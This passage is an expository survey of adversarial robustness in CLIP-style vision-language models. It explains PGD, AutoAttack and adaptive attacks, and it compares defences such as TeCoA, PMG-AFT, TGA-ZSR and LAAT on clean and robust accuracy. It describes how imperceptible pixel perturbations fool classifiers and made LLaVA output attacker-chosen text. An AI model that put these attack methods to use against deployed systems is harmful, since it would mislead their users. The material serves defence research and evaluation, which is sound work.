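# Robustness and accuracy in defences that reshape the embedding space of vision-language models

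## How image-text models classify, how they are attacked, and how the cost of defence is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP turns images and sentences into vectors of the same length, called embeddings, and places an image and a sentence close together in a shared embedding space when the sentence describes the image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with the embeddings of sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the nearest, so it doesn't first need training on labelled cats and dogs.

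An attacker can easily fool this kind of classifier by changing each pixel by an amount too small to see, which can move the image's embedding next to the wrong sentence. Larger systems that contain CLIP's image network, such as LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, are also vulnerable. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports attempts to make LLaVA print six texts of an attacker's choosing, on 25 images each. All 150 attempts succeeded, with changes that no viewer could notice. Most defences lower the model's accuracy on ordinary images, and the measured drop depends a good deal on the images, the attack and the baseline.

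### From similarity to prediction

CLIP has two encoders. The image encoder $f$ maps an image $x$ to a vector, and the text encoder $g$ maps a text $t$ to another. Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)^\top g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

Only direction counts in this formula, since the division removes the length of each vector.

The encoders learned to agree through contrastive pre-training on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives a table of $N \times N$ numbers. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. All other entries match an image with some other image's caption. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, the loss is

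$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term trains the model to place each image closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the second trains it to place each text closer to its own image than to the other images. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number, and multiplying the similarities by $1/\tau$ magnifies the differences between them. CLIP learns $\tau$ during pre-training, with $1/\tau$ capped at 100.

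Classification reuses this machinery. For each class one writes a prompt, such as "a photo of a cat", and computes its embedding once. That vector is the class text embedding, the fixed reference point for the class. The prediction is the class with the highest cosine similarity, and a softmax converts the similarities into probabilities without changing their order:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_k\, s(x,t_k),\qquad p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x,t_j)/\tau}}$$

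The word for this is zero-shot classification, because the model sees no labelled examples of the task, only the names of the classes.

An example with invented numbers shows how little room there is. A photograph of a cat has similarity 0.28 to the cat prompt and 0.25 to the dog prompt, and no other class comes close. The margin, meaning the similarity to the correct class text minus the similarity to the closest wrong one, is 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.03. In angles, the image lies about 73.7 degrees from "cat" and 75.5 degrees from "dog". With $\tau = 0.01$ the softmax still gives "cat" a probability of about 95%, because it multiplies the small gap by a hundred before exponentiating. Now an attacker alters the pixels slightly, and the similarities become 0.24 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog". The margin is −0.03, and CLIP classifies the image as a dog with the same 95% probability. (Ma and colleagues,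 in *TIMA* (2024), subtract the other way round, so that a positive number means an error.)

The margin also has a geometric form that is useful for thinking about defences. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the image embedding scaled to length one, and $\mathbf{t}_y$ and $\mathbf{t}_k$ the scaled text embeddings of the correct class and its nearest rival. Then

$$m=\mathbf{r}^\top(\mathbf{t}_y-\mathbf{t}_k)$$

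If an attack shifts the image embedding by $\Delta\mathbf{r}$, the margin changes by $\Delta\mathbf{r}^\top(\mathbf{t}_y-\mathbf{t}_k)$. A shift perpendicular to the line between the two text embeddings doesn't change the margin between these classes, however large the shift is. An attack succeeds by finding pixel changes that push the image embedding along that line, toward $\mathbf{t}_k$.

### Attacks within a budget

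Attackers could always win by replacing the cat with a picture of a dog, so the question makes sense only under a limit. The usual limit is a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ on every single pixel value:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, so $\varepsilon = 1/255$ lets an attacker change each value by one level. Even this small budget can matter, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and the attacker chooses the direction of change for each. Schlarmann and colleagues judge a budget of 2/255 completely imperceptible and say that an attentive user might notice 4/255.

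Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search within the budget. In this white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and uses them to increase the classification loss $L$, typically the cross-entropy $-\log p(y\mid x)$, as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image $x$, or from $x$ itself.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
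3. Move each pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Clip any value that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, or out of the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one line, in which $\Pi$ is the clipping:

$$x^{(i+1)}=\Pi\left(x^{(i)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(i)},y)\right)$$

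"PGD-10" means PGD run for ten rounds. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and therefore conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients.

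That conjecture depends on PGD working well, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed two ways it can fail. First, a fixed step size is often poor, and taking more steps doesn't help because the loss levels off after a few. Second, the cross-entropy loss can produce gradients that are too small to use. When a model gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. On one CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero. Dividing the model's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack effective again.

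Their remedy is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that leaves no settings for the user to choose. Two are improved versions of PGD. They begin with a large step, halve it when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One of the two maximises the cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form of a new loss, which in its basic version is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

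where $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$ and $\pi$ orders the classes from highest score to lowest. For CLIP the numerator is the margin divided by the temperature, and since the denominator contains the same factor, the temperature drops out. The two remaining members are FAB, a gradient-based attack that works differently from PGD, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and only queries the model, 5,000 times in the standard setting. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models, accuracy under attack came out below the original authors' figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models by more than 10%. They propose it as the "minimal test" for a new defence and do not present it as the strongest attack possible.

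A fixed ensemble of attacks cannot take account of a defence that its designers had never seen. An adaptive attack is built with knowledge of how a particular defence works and targets the whole defended system. If a defence corrects the image embedding before comparing it with the texts, an adaptive attack differentiates through the correction as well. If a defence adds random noise, the attack averages its gradients over many draws of the noise. If a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, the attack substitutes a smooth approximation for that step when computing gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, but the team still got past all thirteen defences, usually with a simpler attack than the one in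 the paper. No single strategy worked on all of them, which is why Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The need for adaptive attacks is the most important caution in evaluating defences that act on an image at test time.

### Training on attacked images

The oldest defence that still stands is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues put it as a min-max problem over the model's weights $\theta$:

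$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss on a given image. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered image. In practice, training alternates between the two steps on each batch, using PGD to approximate the inner maximum and ordinary gradient updates for the outer minimisation. If the inner maximum were exact, a low overall loss would guarantee that few allowed perturbations could fool the model on the training data. PGD doesn't provide this guarantee because it may miss the worst perturbation, so a model trained against a weak attack can still be fooled by a stronger one.

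When the procedure is applied to CLIP, it starts from the pre-trained weights and is called adversarial fine-tuning. Most methods update only the image encoder and leave the text encoder frozen. The loss is usually the cross-entropy over the class names of a labelled dataset. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two passes over ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and estimated that this took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training.

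### Three accuracies and the usual protocol

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. An image that the model gets wrong without an attack counts as wrong in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss a perturbation within the budget that would cause an error. Zero-shot accuracy is accuracy on datasets that the model was neither trained nor fine-tuned on, using only the class names. It can be measured with or without an attack.

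Most papers fine-tune a model on ImageNet or its smaller version, Tiny-ImageNet, then test it without further training on about 14 to 16 other datasets. These cover general objects (CIFAR-10, Caltech-101), pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, textures (DTD) and satellite images (EuroSAT). The most common image encoder is ViT-B/32, a mid-sized transformer that splits each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

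*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) describes two recurring training settings. The lighter one uses two PGD steps at 1/255 and comes from TeCoA, the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP. The heavier one uses ten steps at 2/255 and comes from Schlarmann and colleagues. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) train with five steps at 2/255. They test with only the two PGD-based attacks in AutoAttack, as Schlarmann and colleagues did, but run 20 rounds of each instead of 100. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) train with the lighter setting and test with PGD-10 and the full AutoAttack.

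The results for CLIP without any defence give the starting point from which every gain and loss counts.

| Source | Image encoder | Test datasets | Clean accuracy | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 14 | 62.03% | PGD-10, 1/255 | 3.06% |
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 14 | 62.03% | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 0.05% |
| Cui and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet and 15 others | 65.60% | two AutoAttack members, 2/255 | 0.35% |
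| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 (larger) | 13 | 73.1% | two AutoAttack members, 2/255 | 0.0% |

Changing each pixel value by one level is enough to reduce CLIP's accuracy from 62% to almost zero. The measured accuracy depends on the attack, even for undefended CLIP. On Caltech-101, its accuracy is 14.87% under PGD-10 and 0.43% under AutoAttack with the same budget. The gap can be very large for a defended model. One fine-tuned model that Xing and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 37.93% under PGD-10 and 0.07% under AutoAttack.

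The clean figures also differ, and the different lists of datasets are only part of the reason. With the same ViT-B/32 encoder, undefended CLIP scores 52.13% on Stanford Cars in one of these papers and 58.62% in the other. A defence's loss of clean accuracy can therefore only be judged against the baseline in the same paper. The loss is also hard to interpret without the training budget. Cui and colleagues trained TeCoA at four budgets, and its clean accuracy over their 16 datasets fell from 56.31% at 1/255 to 49.20%, 42.87% and 37.45% at 4/255.

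### Two losses that are easy to confuse

A defence can raise clean accuracy on the dataset used for fine-tuning while lowering it on datasets the model has never seen, so measuring only the first can hide the loss. When Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the larger CLIP encoder on ImageNet with TeCoA at 2/255, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, but the average over 13 unseen datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%.

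The gain in ImageNet accuracy comes largely from the labels. Undefended CLIP classifies ImageNet zero-shot, whereas the fine-tuned model has learned from more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs, so the comparison mixes the effect of adversarial training with that of ordinary supervised learning. FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, trains on the same photographs without their labels and lowers ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 74.9% to 74.2%. It would be fairer to compare the labelled methods with a CLIP fine-tuned on the same labels without attacks, and the gain would then probably shrink or become a loss. Even against undefended CLIP, the labelled methods do not always show a gain. In experiments by Cui and colleagues with the smaller encoder, TeCoA lowered ImageNet accuracy from 61.89% to 55.66%.

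The loss of accuracy on unseen data varies widely between datasets. The same TeCoA model that averaged 60.0% fell only from 83.3% to 80.7% on Caltech-101, but from 77.9% to 50.1% on cars and from 62.6% to 26.1% on satellite images. Accuracy can also fall when the classes are familiar. Xing and colleagues tested PMG-AFT, which keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to those of the original CLIP, on variants of ImageNet that share its classes but contain other kinds of picture. Clean accuracy rose from 59.75% to 61.74% on ImageNet itself but fell from 29.71% to 12.32% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard models tend to get wrong. They take this as a sign that the model has in some way memorised the distribution of ImageNet images.

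Averages can blur the distinction between seen and unseen datasets. The 16-dataset mean of Cui and colleagues includes ImageNet, on which their method gains more than nine points. The method lowers mean clean accuracy by 6.0 points, from 65.60% to 59.60%. Without ImageNet, the loss on the 15 unseen datasets is 7.0 points. The one-point difference is modest, but it is similar in size to the gaps between competing methods.

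### What a defence can alter

A defence in the embedding space can change the margin $\mathbf{r}^\top(\mathbf{t}_y-\mathbf{t}_k)$ by moving the image embedding $\mathbf{r}$ or the class text embeddings $\mathbf{t}_y$ and $\mathbf{t}_k$. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025) and *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) both group methods mainly by whether and when they change the model's parameters. Grouping methods by which embedding they move gives a slightly different classification.

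Some defences, including TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE, alter the image encoder, which changes the embedding of every image, attacked or clean. This is the most thorough intervention, and it puts accuracy on clean images directly at risk, because an encoder that gives an attacked image of a cat a better embedding also gives an untouched satellite photograph a different one.

A defence can move the class text embeddings, which are the reference points for classification. In *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Li and colleagues found that the text embeddings of different classes have high cosine similarity, and their method, LAAT, spreads them apart. TIMA also moves the text embeddings but tries to keep classes with similar meanings near each other. Both methods then train the image encoder to match the new positions, so they change two of the quantities in the formula.

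A defence can also leave both encoders unchanged and correct each image's embedding at test time, after the encoder computes it and before the model compares it with the texts. CLIPure works this way. However, every image needs its own correction, and an adaptive attack can target the correction step too.

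## Aligning attacked images with class names: TeCoA, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR

Adversarial fine-tuning was an established defence for ordinary classifiers before anyone applied it to CLIP. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, found that standard adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset makes CLIP robust only on that dataset and destroys most of its zero-shot ability. The standard procedure treats each class as an index number, such as class 17 of 1,000. The image encoder can then separate the attacked images by any features that distinguish these classes, and nothing in the loss keeps an image's embedding near a text that describes it, as zero-shot classification requires.

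### Class names as targets

Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), replaces the index numbers with the class text embeddings. It minimises the cross-entropy over the probabilities that CLIP already uses for zero-shot classification, computed on attacked images:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{s(z,t_{y_i})/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s(z,t_k)/\tau}}$$

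Here $z$ is an altered version of the training image $x_i$, $y_i$ is its class, and $t_1,\dots,t_K$ are the prompts for the $K$ training classes. Training changes only the image encoder's weights $\theta$, so the image embeddings move while the class text embeddings stay fixed.

The gradient shows in which direction they move. With $\mathbf{r}$ for the scaled embedding of the attacked image, $\mathbf{t}_k$ for the scaled class text embeddings and $p_k$ for the current class probabilities, a step that lowers the loss pushes $\mathbf{r}$ along

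$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\mathbf{t}_y-\sum_k p_k\,\mathbf{t}_k\Big)$$

This points toward the text of the correct class and away from the average of all the class texts, weighted by their probabilities. For the attacked cat photograph, which the model classified as a dog with 95% probability, the expression is $0.95\,(\mathbf{t}_{cat}-\mathbf{t}_{dog})/\tau$, which lies along the line between the two texts. The margin depends on the embedding's position along this line, so TeCoA pushes back against the attack in the direction that matters for the training classes.

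In the original experiment, Mao and colleagues adapted CLIP on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255 and tested it on ImageNet and 15 datasets it had not trained on. Average robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points over undefended CLIP. They also compared fine-tuning with visual prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a small set of extra inputs to add to every image. Fine-tuning did better when the loss used the class texts, and prompt tuning did better otherwise, probably because fine-tuning changes far more of the model and so can do more damage when no text holds the embeddings in place.

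Xing and colleagues later re-ran TeCoA and found a similar gain in robust accuracy. They trained it on ImageNet at 1/255 and averaged the results over 14 unseen datasets. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.05% to 32.17%, but clean accuracy fell from 62.03% to 51.35%.

### What the loss leaves free

Schlarmann and colleagues trace the damage to two properties of the TeCoA loss. One is that it uses only the texts of the training classes. The loss doesn't constrain an image's similarity to any other text, so fine-tuning can badly distort the embedding space around classes that ImageNet lacks.

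The loss depends on the image embedding only through the differences $\mathbf{r}^\top(\mathbf{t}_y-\mathbf{t}_k)$ between training classes. Tiny-ImageNet, the training set in several later papers, has 200 classes, and the differences between 200 text embeddings span at most 199 dimensions. ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions. The encoder can rotate an embedding within the other 313 or more dimensions without changing the loss, yet two kinds of satellite image may differ in exactly those dimensions. ImageNet has enough classes to span the whole space, but the loss still falls whenever an image moves closer to its own class text and further from the rest, whether or not it keeps its old position relative to everything else.

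The loss also ignores the length of an embedding, as cosine similarity does, so fine-tuning can stretch or shrink each image's embedding by a different factor without increasing the loss. But LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, a similar system for captioning images and answering questions, use image embeddings without normalising their length, and their language models were trained on embeddings with the original lengths.

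Schlarmann and colleagues measured the effect on these systems by replacing LLaVA's image encoder with a TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 and leaving the rest unchanged. The average score on unaltered images over two captioning and two question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 61.6. With TeCoA trained at 4/255, it fell to 55.2. The encoder trained at 2/255 did improve robustness, raising the average under attack at 2/255 from 2.25 to 28.3. Its largest relative loss on unaltered images was on TextVQA, which asks about writing inside the picture. The score there dropped from 37.1 to 24.1. Training on ImageNet's class names doesn't reward the encoder for preserving that kind of information. A TeCoA encoder changes both the direction and the length of its embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes to the loss.

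Schlarmann and colleagues say that retraining the part of LLaVA that connects images to language could fix the length problem, but they see no easy solution for the missing texts within supervised training. FARE trains without texts and keeps each image embedding close to its original position.

Other researchers object to using a single target per class. Xing and colleagues point out that TeCoA aligns many different pictures of dogs with one sentence, "a photo of a dog", which risks erasing differences that the encoder had learned. *Robustifying Zero Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a single prompt cannot capture the distribution of a group of related images, such as augmented copies of one photograph.

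### PMG-AFT and the original model's probabilities

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, describe TeCoA's loss of accuracy as overfitting. They measured how far the encoder's weights moved from the original during training on Tiny-ImageNet. Adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights further than fine-tuning on clean images did, and it also reduced clean accuracy more. Averaged over Tiny-ImageNet and 15 other datasets, clean accuracy was 59.98% for the original CLIP, 54.76% after fine-tuning on clean images and 46.99% after TeCoA. So fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset, even without attacked images, would have lost roughly five of the thirteen points that TeCoA lost.

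Their remedy, PMG-AFT, keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder beside the one in training. The loss has three terms:

$$L=L_{robust}+\alpha L_{general}+\beta L_{clean}$$

$$L_{general}=\frac1N\sum_{j}D_{KL}\big(P^{adv}_j\,\|\,P^{ori\text{-}adv}_j\big),\qquad L_{clean}=\frac1N\sum_{j}D_{KL}\big(P^{adv}_j\,\|\,P^{clean}_j\big)$$

$L_{robust}$ is the TeCoA loss. The other two terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. $P^{adv}$ is the set of class probabilities that the encoder in training gives for an attacked image. $L_{general}$ compares these with the original encoder's probabilities for the same attacked image, and $L_{clean}$ compares them with the probabilities from the encoder in training for the clean image. Wang and colleagues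 set both weights to 1.

The divergence terms carry more information than a label, because the probabilities also record which wrong classes lie close to the image. But these terms still depend on the embedding only through its similarity to the names of the training classes, so PMG-AFT narrows but does not close the gap that Schlarmann and colleagues describe.

Wang and colleagues added the two terms one at a time. $L_{general}$ alone raised clean accuracy from 46.99% to 58.28%, within two points of undefended CLIP, but raised robust accuracy under PGD-10 only from 26.96% to 28.44%. Adding $L_{clean}$ then raised robust accuracy to 32.04% but, despite the term's name, lowered clean accuracy to 55.72%.

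Matching the features themselves instead of the output probabilities gave worse results. With cosine distance, clean accuracy was 52.98% and robust accuracy 24.53%. With Euclidean distance, they were 38.32% and 22.90%, both below TeCoA's. This may be because the target features are already wrong at the start of training. The two encoders are identical then, so an attack that fools one also fools the other. Copying the original encoder's features for the attacked image in detail would then work against $L_{robust}$. FARE avoids this problem because its target is the original embedding of the clean image.

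PMG-AFT also outperformed TeCoA in later tests, but by less than in the original paper, especially on clean accuracy. *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports results for both methods trained on Tiny-ImageNet, as Wang and colleagues had done, while Xing and colleagues trained both on ImageNet. The table gives PMG-AFT's gain over TeCoA in percentage points, with every attack at 1/255.

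| Source | Test datasets | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | +8.72 | +4.99 | +7.58 |
| Yu and colleagues | 16 | +0.79 | +4.45 | +4.23 |
| Xing and colleagues | 14 | +2.90 | +2.08 | +1.72 |

The baselines in the original paper are also hard to reconcile with later ones. For undefended CLIP, Wang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 32.42% on Caltech-101 and an average accuracy of 17.38% under PGD, while Yu and colleagues report 85.34% and 4.90%. The later attack ran for 100 rounds instead of ten, but that can't explain the gap in clean accuracy. The later figures for PMG-AFT are probably more reliable.

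### TGA-ZSR and attention maps

Yu and colleagues constrain the encoder at an earlier point. Their method, TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness), dates from 2024, and the 2026 paper extends it and tests it more widely. ViT-B/32 first computes a feature vector for each patch of the image and only then pools these vectors into one embedding. Taking the inner product of every patch vector with the text embedding of the correct class gives one number per patch:

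$$A(x)=f_g(x)\,g(t_y)^\top$$

Here $f_g(x)$ holds the patch features before pooling. The numbers, arranged in a grid and enlarged to the size of the image, form a map of where the image matches the class name. Yu and colleagues found that attacks change this map. In one clean image the high values covered an animal's head, but in the attacked copy they moved elsewhere. In other examples they shifted to a different object or to the background, or disappeared.

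TGA-ZSR therefore adds two terms to the TeCoA loss, both of which measure the distance between attention maps. With $A_\theta$ for the encoder in training and $A_0$ for the frozen original,

$$L=L_{CE}+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i\big\|A_\theta(x_i^{adv})-A_0(x_i)\big\|_2+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i\big\|A_\theta(x_i)-A_0(x_i)\big\|_2$$

The $\alpha$ term, local attention refinement, pulls the attention map of the attacked image toward the original map of the clean image. The $\beta$ term, the global attention constraint, keeps the maps of clean images close to the originals. Both terms take their targets from the original encoder applied to a clean image, so the attack cannot corrupt the targets as it can in PMG-AFT. The main experiments use $\alpha=0.08$ and $\beta=0.05$.

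Yu and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet with two PGD steps at 1/255 and tested on 16 datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet. Against 100 rounds of PGD, TGA-ZSR reached an average robust accuracy of 42.09%, compared with 28.06% for TeCoA and 32.51% for PMG-AFT. Its clean accuracy was also about ten points higher than that of either method. Compared with FARE, it had 23.84 points more robust accuracy and 3.41 points less clean accuracy. The text in the attention map seems to matter. When the team replaced the map with one from Grad-CAM, a standard method that doesn't use text, robust accuracy was 29.47% and clean accuracy 45.02%, both close to TeCoA's.

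The effect of each loss term is known only from Comp-TGA, a successor that Yu and colleagues propose in the same paper. Comp-TGA uses the same loss but corrects the map with a second prompt, "This is not a photo of a [class]". To suppress the background, it multiplies the ordinary map, patch by patch, by one minus the map for the negative prompt.

| Comp-TGA loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD at 1/255 |
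|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 44.97% | 29.45% |
| With the $\alpha$ term (attacked images) | 46.68% | 30.69% |
| With both terms | 55.44% | 44.46% |

The term that compares attacked images with clean ones improves robust and clean accuracy only a little. Almost the whole improvement, 13.77 points of robust accuracy and 8.76 of clean accuracy, comes with the $\beta$ term, which involves no attacked images. Keeping the attention maps of clean images from changing understandably preserves clean accuracy, but it is much less clear why it should add so much robustness, so that gain should be tested with a stronger attack.

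### The gain under stronger attacks

Xu and Sun regard the move from constraining outputs to constraining attention maps as a sign of deeper understanding of the problem. The results under AutoAttack are less encouraging. These are the averages that Yu and colleagues report over their 16 datasets, for models trained at 1/255:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
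| CLIP | 64.42% | 4.90% | 0.09% | 3.25% |
| TeCoA | 45.81% | 28.06% | 26.55% | 14.20% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.60% | 32.51% | 30.78% | 19.64% |
| FARE | 59.85% | 18.25% | 19.78% | 4.43% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.44% | 42.09% | 30.77% | 11.48% |

TeCoA and PMG-AFT lose less than two points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, whereas TGA-ZSR loses more than eleven. TGA-ZSR's lead over PMG-AFT disappears, and its lead over FARE shrinks from 23.84 points to 10.99. Part of the remaining lead over FARE comes from two datasets that are poor tests of zero-shot robustness: Tiny-ImageNet, which is the training set, and PCAM, a medical dataset with only two classes. On PCAM, TGA-ZSR scores 48.01%, slightly worse than guessing, and FARE scores 10.23%. On the other 14 datasets, the lead over FARE is 8.4 points.

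A lead of that size would still be worth losing 3.41 points of clean accuracy, but the two figures come from different models. Yu and colleagues reduced $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.009 for the AutoAttack experiments, while the clean accuracy of 56.44% comes from the main setting. In Comp-TGA, removing the $\beta$ term entirely lowered clean accuracy to 46.68%, about the same as PMG-AFT's. The TGA-ZSR model with 30.77% accuracy under AutoAttack therefore probably had a clean accuracy between these two values, and it is uncertain how much of its advantage over PMG-AFT remains. FARE's accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which should be the weaker attack, so its two columns may not describe the same model either.

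Yu and colleagues also built adaptive attacks for each method, under which TGA-ZSR kept 39.55% accuracy and PMG-AFT 29.82%. The TGA-ZSR figure is hard to take as a worst case, because AutoAttack, which does not use attention maps, lowered it to 30.77%. TeCoA's figures under the adaptive attack match its PGD figures to the second decimal on all 16 datasets, so its adaptive attack may not have been new. Yu and colleagues list the limited improvement under AutoAttack as a limitation and say that the adaptive attacks may need further refinement. Comp-TGA, the successor to TGA-ZSR, does slightly better under AutoAttack, at 31.41%, which is 0.63 points above PMG-AFT.

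A larger budget also reverses the order. Under PGD at 2/255, twice the training budget, TGA-ZSR falls to 11.48%, below both PMG-AFT and TeCoA. Xing and colleagues independently tested the defences at that budget on 14 datasets. On average, TGA-ZSR kept 9.31% under PGD but 0.02% under AutoAttack, the same as undefended CLIP, while TeCoA kept 16.57% and PMG-AFT 17.00%. They suggest that TGA-ZSR may have overfitted to the training budget of 1/255. This would explain its weakness at 2/255, but not the difference between two attacks with the same budget, which suggests that much of the robustness measured with PGD is not real.

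Recent papers, including those by Xing and colleagues and Cui and colleagues, use TeCoA and PMG-AFT mainly as baselines. Xing and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on labelled classes itself limits them.

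## Spreading the class text embeddings apart: LAAT

TeCoA, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR keep CLIP's class text embeddings fixed and retrain the image encoder. In *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Li and colleagues argue that these embeddings, which they call anchors, make poor targets for adversarial training because they are too close together. Their method, LAAT (language-driven, anchor-based adversarial training), therefore spreads the anchors apart before training the image encoder.

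### The high cosine similarity problem

Li and colleagues saw the problem when they adversarially trained a ResNet18, a small image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The only objective was to maximise the cosine similarity between each attacked image's embedding and the text embedding of its class. With CLIP's text embeddings of the classes as targets, accuracy rose very slowly. After 200 passes through the data, it was still far below what the same network reached with targets from MMC, an older method that places the class vectors as far apart as possible.

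They then measured the cosine similarity between the 100 class texts, which averaged 0.761, an angle of about 40 degrees, for the text encoder paired with ViT-B/16. Four other CLIP text encoders gave means between 0.700 and 0.779. By comparison, MMC's targets have a mean below zero, and the class vectors that a ResNet18 learns during adversarial training have a mean close to zero. The shared wording of the prompts doesn't explain the high values, since random sentences from Wikipedia had a mean similarity of at least 0.67.

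A mean cosine this high implies that the class texts have a large part in common. For $N$ vectors of length one with mean pairwise cosine $c$, the average vector $\mathbf{m}$ satisfies

$$\|\mathbf{m}\|^2=\frac{1+(N-1)\,c}{N}$$

With $N=100$ and $c=0.761$, the shared vector $\mathbf{m}$ has a length of about 0.87. Each class text is the sum of this vector and a remainder, $\mathbf{t}_k=\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{d}_k$. Only the remainder distinguishes one class from another, and its length is typically only about 0.49.

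The shared part may be left over from the start of CLIP's training. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) found that, in 50 random initialisations of CLIP, texts start in one tight cluster and images in another, and the clusters are much farther apart than they are wide. They prove that, under certain conditions, contrastive training preserves this separation while aligning images and texts in the other directions. They study the gap between images and texts, but a text cluster that stayed in its starting region would also explain why unrelated sentences have similar embeddings.

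Li and colleagues explain the harm by arguing that class texts close to each other are also close to the decision boundary between them, which could leave more room for adversarial examples. They suggest this could be why TeCoA fails against strong attacks at 8/255. Xu and Sun repeat the explanation and describe the boundaries between CLIP's classes as very narrow.

### The expansion algorithm

To spread the class text embeddings apart, LAAT treats them as points around the pole of a sphere and stretches the cluster until it covers a hemisphere. This step needs no training.

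1. Add up the class texts and scale the sum to length one. This gives the centre of the cluster, $\mathbf{v}$.
2. Rotate all the texts together so that $\mathbf{v}$ lands on the pole, $(1,0,\dots,0)$. The angles between the texts don't change.
3. Measure each text's polar angle $\theta_i$, which is its angle from the pole, and find the largest, $\theta_0$.
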